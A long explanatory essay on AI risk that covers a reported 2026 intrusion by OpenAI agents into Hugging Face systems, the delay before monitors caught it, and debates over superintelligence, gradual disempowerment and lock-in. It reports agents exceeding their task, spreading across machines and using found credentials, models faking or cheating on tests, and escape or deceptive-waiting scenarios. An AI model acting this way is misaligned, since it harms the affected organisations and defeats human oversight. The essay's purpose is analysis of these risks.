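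The significance of a 60% success rate depends on how many steps must succeed and how many agents try. Suppose self-replication takes four steps and a model has a 60% chance of completing each. A single attempt then has a 0.6⁴, or about 13%, chance of success. If 20 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.87²⁰, or about 94%. The real chance could be lower because attempts wouldn't be independent, since a good defense would stop many of them in the same way. But it could also be higher if agents share what they learn, as the July agents did.

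The incident adds some evidence about whether AI agents could spread under real conditions. The agents found credentials, ran code on strangers' machines and stored files on an outside service, all of which would help a system trying to spread. They did this while the companies were defending themselves. But the agents weren't trying to copy themselves, so we can't tell how far they would have spread if they had tried.

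### Was it caught in time?

On the optimistic reading, the July intrusion was the kind of frightening but survivable accident from which people often learn to be safer. The agents did limited damage, both companies repaired most of it within weeks, and OpenAI changed how it monitors its models. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and software its customers use.

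On a pessimistic reading, AI systems are already causing trouble faster than people notice it. Almost eight days passed between the agents' first command on Hugging Face's machines and the alert that made OpenAI stop its tests. That is more than 14 times as long as the agents took to spread from one machine to several clusters. The alert was about the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, not on Hugging Face's. OpenAI had also failed to act on several earlier signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

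These agents should also have been easy to catch. They left tens of thousands of messages in a shared place, and by July 4 they had used the shared software so heavily that it stopped working. A system trying to hide from people would have left far fewer signs of its activity.

Luck helped too. Early on July 12, many agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs unexpectedly. The attack had already slowed considerably when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents.

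OpenAI's improvements are real but less reassuring than they sound. The company tested its new monitoring against an attack it already understood, and a different failure gave another of its models access to the internet in September. A hundredfold reduction also matters less when agents share discoveries. If there had been seven attackers instead of 700, one might still have found a way in and told the others.

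Both readings can be correct, because OpenAI was slow to discover what its agents were doing but quick to stop them once it knew. It could still stop them after eight days because they had no way to put themselves beyond its reach in that time. If one had copied its weights to a hidden server on the first day, the same delay could have been disastrous. The intrusion is therefore a counterexample to the claim that people never get a second chance, but only for systems that still depend on their developer's computers.

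Detected cases alone also make it hard to judge how well detection works. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reports, but nobody knows how many went unnoticed. Staging escapes is one way to estimate the number. If monitors catch 45 out of 50 staged escapes, and have also caught 45 real ones, they probably missed about five real ones. OpenAI's exercises during its September pause, in which agents tried to break out of its systems, could provide such numbers. The estimate would be too low if real escapes were harder to spot than staged ones, which is likely if the systems involved were trying to hide.

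## The argument that superintelligence would end human life

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could switch them off. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody could do that to a superintelligence, and that it would kill everyone. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has studied the alignment of superintelligence for about two decades. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also its conclusion. Their argument has five premises:

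1. Training shapes how an AI system behaves without settling what it aims at.
2. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere.
3. A superintelligence would be so much more capable than people that it would win any conflict with them.
4. Safety methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones.
5. If they fail on a superintelligence, nobody gets a second try.

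The last premise is the one that makes the outcome irreversible. If a misaligned superintelligence did only as much damage as a terrible war, the survivors could learn from it and build the next system differently.

### How training could produce the wrong aims

An AI system doesn't need feelings to have an aim in this sense. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program. If you block one of its plans, it finds another, and nothing you do will make it play less hard. MIRI expects companies to build AI that is just as persistent, because they want it to finish long projects, which keep running into obstacles.

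Developers can't write an aim directly into such a system. They adjust billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, and many different aims could produce the same good behavior. In an answer on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might end up preferring bright colors, smooth arm movements or approving looks, and any of these preferences would get the barn painted. The owner would find out which one it had only when the AI could satisfy that preference in some other way.

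Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, but people came to want sweet food and sex, then invented junk food and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll, though they caution against taking it too seriously. It asked respondents whether they would pay a dollar to have one of their chromosomes in each of a million babies born next year. Since humans have 46 chromosomes, that is genetically like having about 21,700 children, but about 49% of respondents said no.

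Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, think full automation is inevitable but don't think extinction is. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they object that natural selection can change only genes, which don't store what a person learns in a lifetime. Training, they argue, is more like upbringing because it adjusts every number in an AI's network. A child raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

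This is a good objection to the analogy, but upbringing isn't completely reliable either. S.K., a reader who wrote a point-by-point reply, gives the example of extramarital sex, which people still have in societies that condemn it.

Both sides also appeal to how AI systems behave now. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases of bad behavior, including an early version of Claude Opus 4 that tried to write self-spreading malware, a Claude model that faked the results of coding tests, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that such behavior is rare, and that it is human rather than alien because Hitler was a real person. S.K. answers that human-like drives would hardly be reassuring if they included the ones that led Germans to Nazism. A superintelligence with Hitler's aims would be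 as dangerous as one with aims nobody could understand. But most people aren't mass murderers, so if training on human writing gives AI roughly human aims, those aims are much more likely to be decent than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose.

Barnett and colleagues' most serious complaint is that no observation could count against the theory, because bad behavior by an AI would confirm it and good behavior might be a pretense. They compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is plotting to poison the office.

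Good behavior is some evidence of good aims, but it can be weak evidence. Suppose a safe AI has a 99% chance of passing a test, and an unsafe AI that can tell it is being tested has a 90% chance. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the test should, after a pass, put the probability that the AI is safe at 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%. A thousand independent passes would be overwhelming evidence, but an AI that recognizes one test will probably recognize the others, so its passes probably aren't independent. The coworker's case is different because we know a great deal about why people bake. Still, Barnett and colleagues are right that a theory deserves more confidence when it makes risky predictions in advance, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer few about the systems of the next year or two.

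In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that odd aims would be a problem in a system that pursues its own long-term goals as hard as it can. But he thinks developers should build systems that follow instructions in safe ways, which leaves much more room for error in their aims. He adds that AI models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they probably acquire human concepts such as honesty early on. MIRI agrees that an AI can understand ethics, but doubts that anyone knows how to make it act on that understanding.

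### Why the wrong aims would be fatal

MIRI gives three reasons to expect a misaligned superintelligence to kill people. The superintelligence could take the matter and energy they need to survive. It could see them as a threat, since they might build a rival superintelligence. It could also kill them by accident, if its factories and power plants gave off so much heat and waste that the Earth became uninhabitable.

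A superintelligence would not need to hate people to end human life, just as builders don't need to hate the crabgrass they clear from a construction site. *AI Safety*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, suggests that a superintelligence might ignore people, as people mostly ignore ants, and take an interest in other parts of the universe. That is possible, but people destroy ants' nests when they want to build on the land, and a superintelligence would start out on the same planet as us.

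Some economists' reasoning suggests that a superintelligence would rather trade with us than end human life. According to Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain from trading with someone worse. MIRI replies that the law fails when the stronger side gains more by taking over than by trading, just as people didn't keep trading with horses once they had cars.

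To argue that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as ordinary people. Every week, they would do about 200 years' worth of thinking. MIRI admits that experiments would slow them down. If 1% of their work consists of experiments that take as long as ever, they would progress only about 100 times as fast as we do, or about two years' worth a week. That would still be frightening, but for the first few months the conflict would look less like a modern army facing a medieval one. MIRI thinks a superintelligence would shorten the delays by simulating experiments and by working with very small machines or microbes, which act quickly, but nobody knows how much this would help.

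### No second try

In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky writes that practically all the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try", meaning the first time people run an AI that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. He believes scientists would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He thinks we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if we had a textbook from a century in the future.

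People can learn a lot from weaker systems, but those lessons also have to hold for a superintelligence. Suppose a safety plan relies on 20 assumptions that researchers have tested only on weak systems, and each has a 95% chance of holding for a superintelligence. If the assumptions are independent and the plan needs all of them, its chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% each, it is about 82%. Engineers usually add backups so that one failed assumption doesn't ruin the plan, but backups help less against an opponent that looks for weak points.

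Barnett and colleagues doubt there will be a sharp line between an AI too weak to resist and one too strong to stop. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AI to spend a long time in this middle range, where developers can find problems and fix them, as OpenAI did from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

A comment under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the usual answer, which is that at some point people go from failures they can learn from to failures that kill them, and moving gradually between the two "does not change the need to generalize across them." Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to raising dragons, which will be able to burn you to death once grown, however slowly they grow.

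Gradual progress still helps. If the first dangerous model is only slightly more capable than the last safe one, a method that worked on the safe one is more likely to work again. An engineer who has built bridges of 100, 110 and 120 meters has good reason to trust her methods at 130. But a misaligned AI might behave well because it is still too weak to win, and stop once it is strong enough, so even a small increase in capability could change its behavior when past results gave no reason to expect it. How reassuring gradual progress is therefore depends on whether researchers can detect this strategy before the system is strong enough to win.

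### A forecast with an "if" in it

*Book Review* spells out the conditions missing from the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's claim is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, using anything close to current techniques. The reviewer would add "probably" before "dies". Yudkowsky and Soares also say in *Resources for Part II* that the book's extinction story "isn't a prediction" but one of many ways things could go.

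MIRI calls extinction the default outcome, and its leaders put the chance at over 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. But it also says that such a response could avert catastrophe. People who call MIRI's leaders fatalists have therefore misread them, because they think governments' choices could greatly change the probability of extinction.

They want a worldwide halt until there is scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence without destroying themselves. As a start, MIRI wants governments to create an "off switch" for frontier AI. Governments would find out who is working on it, track the chips, move the most advanced work to a few monitored sites, and agree in advance who can order a shutdown. They could do all this before deciding whether to use the switch, which would also be useful in lesser emergencies.

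Yudkowsky was gloomier about this in 2022, when he wrote that people couldn't simply decide not to build AGI, because chips were everywhere and knowledge kept spreading. He expected five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer could. If every powerful developer held back, that would only delay the disaster, unless progress in both chips and software stopped completely. He has not found a way around that condition since, and a worldwide ban is an attempt to meet it.

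### Dying with dignity

The nearest thing to a sinking-ship view in this debate is a post that Yudkowsky published in April 2022. He wrote that humanity was clearly not going to solve alignment, and that people should aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. (The date was April 1, and he left it to readers to decide whether he was joking.)

Yudkowsky measures dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so anyone who doubles the odds earns one bit. Doubling odds of 1 to 999 raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%, while doubling even odds raises it from 50% to 67%. The second increase is more than 160 times as large, but each earns one bit. The scale is a way to stay motivated when the probabilities look hopeless, though someone choosing between projects should still compare how much each would raise the probability of survival.

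Yudkowsky still wants people to go on with alignment research, tell the truth about their chances, and rest when they need to. He warns them against panic and against desperate schemes justified only by the claim that everyone will die otherwise. If he is wrong about AI in a way that makes the problem easier, he wants people to be ready to take advantage of it. Even at his most pessimistic, then, he doesn't make the mistake of the Idle Argument, which concludes that effort is pointless if the outcome is already fixed.

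### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with nearly all of this. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to reorganize before they could make good use of it. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that what a system can do depends on the access people give it, however clever it is. So they would rather control AI by limiting its permissions, monitoring what it does and installing automatic cut-offs than by trying to give it perfect aims.

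They expect the market to catch many dangerous systems early. No company would put an AI in charge of a factory before it had done well at smaller jobs, and a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at those.

The argument that we can test an AI on small jobs before giving it a factory is persuasive for a clumsy AI, but much less so for a deceptive one. MIRI compares such testing to deciding whether to trust somebody with great power by watching them play a board game when they know you are watching. A system that was only waiting for its chance would do the small jobs well and then be given the factory.

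The Hugging Face intrusion complicates both sides' arguments. The agents took access that nobody had meant to give them, so their formal permissions were a poor guide to what they could do, but ordinary security measures were enough to stop them.

Lawfare's review of the book calls its central thesis unproven and lists three questions the book doesn't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mostly about the last question. If companies and governments make their computers, laboratories and power grids harder to attack before then, a superintelligence would find it harder to overthrow humanity, though it might still succeed.

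### The alignment evidence from 2026

Events in 2026 give some support to the claim that training doesn't settle an AI's aims. Many of the July agents attacked Hugging Face although they recognized that this was outside their task, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests. Yudkowsky and Soares had already described similar behavior in chatbots, which will explain that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions and then encourage such delusions themselves.

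None of these systems showed signs of wanting to harm humanity. The July agents were also far less likely to attack infrastructure when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software that its customers use, which suggests that developers have a lot of influence over what their models do. But a single lapse by a superintelligence could end human life. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice.

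The most hopeful possibility is that AI will do the alignment research itself. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that copies of Claude had beaten the company's researchers at one alignment problem, which was to let a weak AI supervise the training of a stronger one without holding it back. The copies of Claude closed nearly all of the gap between the two models' abilities, compared with about a quarter for the researchers. However, a computer could score attempts at this problem, some of the copies tried to cheat, and the best method made no clear difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. Models did badly at METR's November task of designing tests of AI systems, which takes more judgment.

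MIRI considers it unsound to rely on unaligned AI for alignment research at all. People can easily see whether a score went up, but not whether a plan to align a superintelligence would work, which is what they would most need to check. A reasonable answer is that AI could first help with the parts people can check. That would help researchers, but they would still have no way to verify the rest.

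### Could safety work make things worse?

Cappelen and colleagues, who are philosophers, offer an argument that should worry optimists and pessimists alike. Imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks you for chalk, which would improve her grip. The chalk won't save her, but it will help her climb higher before she falls, so you shouldn't give it to her. They think safety work on AI may be like chalk:

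1. AI will certainly suffer a safety failure at some point. (They define a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety work means that AI will be more powerful when it first fails.
4. You shouldn't do something if you expect it to make things worse.

They present the argument as a puzzle, without insisting that its conclusion is true, and challenge people who work on safety to say which premise is false.

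Some risk of failure every year doesn't make eventual failure certain. If the risk is 20% in the first year and halves each year, the chance that AI never fails is about 65%. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of failure within a century is 63%, and over enough centuries failure is almost certain. Cappelen and colleagues expect the risk to stop falling at some level, because every safety measure relies on fallible people and machines. They also think that safety requires precision, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. These are reasons to expect failures, but they don't show that failure is certain.

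The argument also covers only the first failure. Suppose that without safety work, AI fails next year and kills 10,000 people, and that with safety work, it fails in ten years and kills 10 million. Safety work looks terrible if we compare only these two failures. But if developers carry on after the small disaster, the large one may happen anyway, in which case safety work would have saved 10,000 lives by preventing the small one.

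So the comparison depends on whether safety work or a small, early disaster is more likely to prevent the large one. If safety work has a 5% chance of preventing it and an early disaster has a 2% chance of preventing it, the expected number of deaths is 9.5 million with safety work and 9.81 million without. If the early disaster's chance of preventing it is 10% instead, the figure without safety work falls to 9.01 million, which favours the argument made by Cappelen and colleagues.

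The evidence from 2026 counts against this, though it comes from much smaller failures. OpenAI and Anthropic responded to theirs by pausing for a few weeks, adding safety measures and starting again. Cappelen and colleagues reply to people who hope to learn from failure that the same argument will apply to the next round of AI development. But that means withholding safety work helps only if an early failure makes people stop development altogether.

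There is also a limit to how much worse a later failure can be. A fall from 500 feet is no worse than one from 200, because both kill the climber. Cappelen and colleagues concede this about climbing, but think AI might do things worse than killing everyone. If extinction is the worst that could happen, and AI is already powerful enough to cause it, safety work that delays it gives people extra years of life without making the eventual failure worse.

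Despite all these objections, the argument is right that safety work encourages developers to build more powerful systems and to trust them with more. Anthropic said so in its 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. It judged the model its best-aligned so far but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk, just as an experienced mountain guide can put clients in more danger than a novice by taking them on harder climbs.

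The example also leaves out the most obvious advice for the climber, which is to come down. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research as a possible consequence of their argument, and MIRI wants a ban for its own reasons.

### What it is worth to wait

It can be worth waiting to learn more before taking an irreversible step, even if the step will probably go well. Suppose a successful superintelligence is worth 100, a catastrophe 0, and the present 20, and the chance of success is 80%. The expected value of building superintelligence now is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80.

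Now suppose people can wait until they know whether it would succeed. If it would (80%), they build it and get 100. If it wouldn't (20%), they don't build it and keep the 20 they have. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, minus any loss from the delay. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if that loss is less than 4 points.

That is a small margin, and somebody who wants to hurry could cite it. But it changes a great deal with the assumptions:

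| Assumptions | Building now | Waiting, before its cost | Waiting beats building now if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 80 | 84 | 4 |
| Chance of success is 50% | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Catastrophe is worth −1,000 | −120 | 84 | 204 |
| Research would reveal only half of the coming catastrophes | 80 | 82 | 2 |
| A rival builds it anyway, with the same chance of success | 80 | 80 | 0 |

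The value assigned to a catastrophe has the largest effect. Setting it at 0 makes losing everything only 20 points worse than the present, which ignores the good future that people would also lose. Someone who gives great weight to future generations will choose a number far below zero, and would then rather never build superintelligence than build it now. Someone who accepts MIRI's estimate would also rather never build it than build it now. With a 10% chance of success, building now is worth 10, never building is worth 20, and waiting to find out is worth 28 before subtracting what is lost by waiting.

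Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on whose future one counts. If the project would have succeeded, a ten-year delay means ten more years in a world worth 20 instead of 100. Averaged over a good future that lasts 1,000 years, the expected loss is 0.8 × 80 × 10/1,000, or 0.64 points, so waiting is well worth it under the original assumptions. For somebody with 40 years left to live who counts only those years, the loss is 16 points, and she should want to go ahead at once. With these numbers, a ten-year wait is worthwhile if the good future would last more than 160 years.

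People also have to learn something while they wait. MIRI thinks it could take several generations of researchers to learn how to align a superintelligence. If the research makes no progress, waiting only adds to the losses from delay. Whoever waits must also still be able to decide at the end. If a rival goes ahead in the meantime, even perfect knowledge is useless, so only people who can get everyone else to wait too can gain the 4 points.

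## Giving up control by degrees, and whether it could be taken back

MIRI's argument depends on one event, the first time somebody runs an AI that could kill everyone. People could also lose control without such an event, by giving AI one job after another, each for a good reason. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could leave humanity permanently unable to influence its own future, even if AI never makes a sudden leap in capability and no AI system tries to seize power.

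### Why economies, states and cultures have served people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The other is that all three depend on people. A café owner who wants your money has to sell coffee you like, and you have money because somebody needs your work. Pay for labor is about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so the economy is mostly people making things for other people. If AI does the work, money stops going mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want.

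States depend on people too. They tax people's work, recruit soldiers and police from the population, and rely on officials who can refuse an order. Even a dictator needs people to staff his secret police, so he has to keep at least some of them from hating him. He wouldn't have to if the police were obedient machines.

Culture is a less obvious case. Ideas spread from person to person, so an idea that ruins the communities that adopt it eventually runs out of people to spread it, which limits its harm. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could ruin people and still keep spreading. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now take on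 a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because AI models reproduce it so easily.

These systems can correct one another, as when governments regulate companies or public opinion restrains governments, but their influence on one another can also do harm. Tobacco companies used their profits to influence both the law and public opinion about smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers can likewise lobby for rules that make replacing them easier, then spend the extra profit on more lobbying.

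### A state that lives on taxes from AI

Suppose a country taxes all income at 30%, and AI gradually takes over its economy. The government shares out some of the proceeds. These figures are invented, with national income today set at 100:

| | Today | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Profits, increasingly from AI | 40 | 140 | 380 |
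| Tax revenue | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| Government payments to citizens | 5 | 30 | 80 |
| Citizens' after-tax wages plus payments | 47 | 72 | 94 |

Citizens get richer throughout. But today a general strike would cost the government at least 60% of its revenue, and in practice almost all of it, because companies can't make profits without workers. In year 20 a strike would cost it about 5%. By then, citizens depend on the government for 80 of their 94 points of income.

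Redistribution solves the economic problem, but people then have to trust the state much more, just as the state stops depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

Suppose that in year 21 a new government halves the payments, to 40, to pay for data centers or weapons. Citizens' income falls to 54. They are angry, but still better off than their parents were. Later the government halves the payments again, and income falls to 34, well below today's level. By now most people would gladly strike, but a strike would hardly affect the government.

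The best real-world evidence comes from countries that depend on oil income. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on these *rentier states*, whose governments need less from taxpayers and can use oil money to keep the army and the rich on their side. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it puts the state's oil income into a fund and limits how much of it governments can spend. It also needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. A state that got everything it needed from AI would need its citizens less than any oil state has, so the survival of Norway's good institutions under oil wealth doesn't show that such institutions would survive dependence on AI.

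### Why no single moment marks the loss

It's hard to say when the citizens in the example lost control, because no government abolished elections and each year looked much like the last. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes the same point about gradual loss of control, which it attributes to many interacting systems rather than one AI or one defining event. In its account, society may grow weaker until some critical event sets off a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues' account doesn't require such an event.

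A loss can become irreversible because the means of reversing it disappear before anyone wants to use them, even if nobody crosses the kind of line people usually picture. In the example, citizens could easily have changed course in year 10, but nearly everyone was pleased with how things were going. By the time they wanted to change course, they had no way to make the government listen.

Skills can disappear in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for jobs they think AI will soon do. If surgeons work for 40 years and nobody new enters the profession, half of them will be left after 20 years and none after 40. A country that wanted human surgeons again at that point would have none left to teach new ones.

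People who want to be able to reverse course have to protect that ability before they seem to need it. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital, and to track how many major company decisions AI makes and how hard the law is for people to understand. A parliament could also decide now what it will do if, for example, taxes on wages fall below a third of tax revenue, but it would have to keep that commitment later, when doing so would be much harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps, because companies will want to get around them and countries that adopt them may fall behind. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of control, though they believe it is still possible to intervene.

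Their forecast also assumes that AI keeps improving throughout. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies this as an assumption they share. It is a big assumption, because if wages collapsed, voters might elect a government that shut down data centers while politicians still needed their support. In the example, people had no reason to object until year 21, but only because the government was generous for 20 years. A less generous government would have provoked them while they could still fight back.

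### Whether shares, votes or loyal AI would protect people

Workers who lose their wages could still live on investments, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners can lose power too. They cite Millidge's (2025) example of the English aristocrats, who owned most of the land when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. If an economy grows by 30% a year and a landowner's holdings grow by 3%, her share of the economy's wealth falls by 99% in 20 years. An investor can avoid most of this by owning a piece of every company, which was much harder in 1800. But if she spends part of her returns and her holdings grow by 25% a year, her share still falls by more than half in 20 years.

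Property also has to be enforceable. In *Against Against Handover* (Astral Codex Ten, October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an economy in which everyone owns an equally productive AI. He thinks a coup would still be possible, because military AIs have to take orders from someone, and whoever gives the orders could take everyone else's AI away.

Voting might protect people whom the economy doesn't need. Retired people do little paid work and no army drafts them, but politicians court them because they vote. But somebody has to carry out what voters decide. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament, many of the soldiers held back, and lawmakers got inside and voted the decree down within hours. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue but matter less and less, as politicians rely on AI to draft laws and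 interpret existing ones, and as AI-run police learn to stop protests before they start.

AI that faithfully does what its owner wants isn't enough either, because workers can still lose their influence. Suppose 100 companies each pay $10 million in wages, and workers spend all of it, divided equally among the 100 companies. A company that automates alone saves $10 million and loses only $100,000 in sales, so a loyal AI will advise its owner to go ahead. If all 100 follow this advice, each loses $10 million in sales unless the owners spend what they have saved. If the owners do spend it, the companies keep their sales but make what owners want instead of what workers want.

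A more promising idea, which Kulveit and colleagues consider worth developing, is to give every citizen an AI that acts as their agent. In year 10 of the example, these agents could have warned people that their bargaining power was shrinking and helped them negotiate guarantees while they could still strike. By year 20 the agents would have very little to bargain with, so getting them early matters a great deal.

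Competition among AIs may keep any one of them from taking over, as some people hope, but it doesn't protect people from losing control. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, a newsletter post, expects billions of AIs working for eight billion people instead of one or two AIs running everything. That would make a sudden takeover harder. But in Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition drives people out of decision-making, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision loses to one that doesn't.

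### How an arrangement could last forever

People have lost control of their governments many times and have usually regained it when regimes fell. Kulveit and colleagues think this is largely because every regime so far has needed people. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines what could happen once a regime no longer needs them. *Lock-in* means that a state of the world, such as a set of rulers or values, keeps itself in place for a very long time. The paper concludes that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AGI and let it defend itself, the institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

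Lasting control first requires a founder's values to survive unchanged. Founders die, and their successors believe something slightly different. Mikhail Gorbachev led the party that Lenin had founded, but he didn't want what Lenin wanted. An AI that holds a founder's values is a file that can be copied exactly. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies in different places, each has a 1% chance of damage in any year, and a checksum shows which copies to replace. If the damage is independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or about one in 100 trillion over a million years. Whenever officials disagree about what the founder meant, they can start up a fresh copy and ask it.

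This solves the problem of forgetting but handles new situations less well. A copy started in the year 9000 will face questions that no one imagined when it was made, and two copies that see different evidence might answer them differently. The founders would also first have to solve the alignment problem, which means knowing how to build an AI that really holds the values they chose.

The institution also has to survive the death of its leaders and the disloyalty of its staff. Spain held free elections 19 months after Francisco Franco died in 1975. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and failed, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. An AI ruler wouldn't die of old age, and AI troops could be exact copies of a model that never refuses orders. But identical troops would share the same flaws, so a hacker who found a way to control one could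 quickly control them all, which nobody could do with a human army.

Finally, the institution must have no outside rival strong enough to remove it. The Khmer Rouge killed well over a million Cambodians, and their rule ended in January 1979 because Vietnam invaded. A world government would have no neighbor to invade it. No world government has ever existed, so all the evidence that regimes eventually fall comes from regimes that had neighbors, and we can't infer from it how long one without neighbors would last. But history does give some reason to doubt that a world government will form. Many rulers have wanted to govern the world and none has managed it, and the United States and China have so far struggled to agree on much smaller things.

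For a regime to be likely to last 1,000 years, AI would have to greatly reduce its chance of falling each year. A regime with a 2% yearly chance of falling has about one chance in 600 million of lasting that long. If AI cut the yearly chance to one in a million, the regime would have a 99.9% chance of lasting 1,000 years, but only a 37% chance of lasting a million. So even if every regime eventually falls, one could still last through the next 30 generations.

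Alexander warns that defenders of freedom have to keep winning forever, while a would-be dictator "only needs to win once". In the past, dictators have also had to keep winning, against every new plot and every new generation, but with lock-in a single win would be enough.

The philosopher William MacAskill also discusses this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he disputes the claim that the effects of anything people do now will fade over time. He considers how institutions run by AGI, rulers who live indefinitely, and people who can choose the values of the beings that come after them could make those effects last. Lock-in doesn't have to be bad, since a society could lock in free elections or a ban on torture. But it would also lock in its mistakes, and most past societies would have locked in slavery.

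Humans could also lose control for good without anybody locking anything in. Britain has had many rulers since the Roman army left, but none of them restored Roman rule. An economy run by competing AIs might keep changing forever without returning power to people.

### The case for handing over on purpose

Some people would hand over control deliberately. Alexander distinguishes two groups that critics often confuse. Successionists want AI to replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humans' expense, and he calls that very bad. Handoverists, whose view he finds plausible, put human interests first but think aligned AIs in positions of power might serve those interests better than people would.

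His argument is strongest on the army. Keeping AI soldiers under human control means in practice that some particular person gives the orders, with no human soldiers to hold back as they did in Seoul. He therefore wants AI soldiers to be loyal to democracy itself, so that they would refuse to help any president stage a coup. He admits that this already hands over control, because the government would ultimately rest on what AIs believe. In his view this isn't fundamentally different from relying on human soldiers, "just more final".

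The finality of replacing human soldiers with AI matters because a human army changes as new recruits join every year and bring new ideas about what their country stands for. If AI soldiers had a mistaken idea of democracy, citizens might need the soldiers' permission to correct it.

Alexander then makes bolder proposals. In one, voters can elect an AI president that is honest, kind and wiser than the other candidates. In another, each citizen trains an AI to vote as they would if they had thousands of hours to study the issues, and can overrule it at any time. He treats government as a service, like garbage collection, that machines may as well provide if they do it better. He also thinks insisting on human rule does harm, because bad politicians cause deaths. In his boldest proposal, once people are convinced that a godlike AI is fully aligned, they ask it to arrange the world as it sees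 fit.

These proposals differ most in whether people could undo them. Voters could replace an AI president after four years if the army and the courts would enforce the result, and citizens who overrule their AI representatives would get their votes back at once, but nobody could overrule the godlike AI. Someone could therefore accept most of Alexander's argument about competence and still reject his last step, because it is often better to wait and learn more before doing something irreversible.

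### The dispute of November 2026

In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes meeting people in San Francisco who think the last step is coming anyway. A man who builds AI at one of the big companies told her that once superintelligence arrives, "which we cannot stop at this point", he can't see any future for humanity except permanent rule by an AI, which he hopes will be benevolent. He didn't want this, but he preferred it to everyone dying.

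He may be right that he can't stop it as a single engineer, but he seems to have concluded from his own lack of options that nobody else has any.

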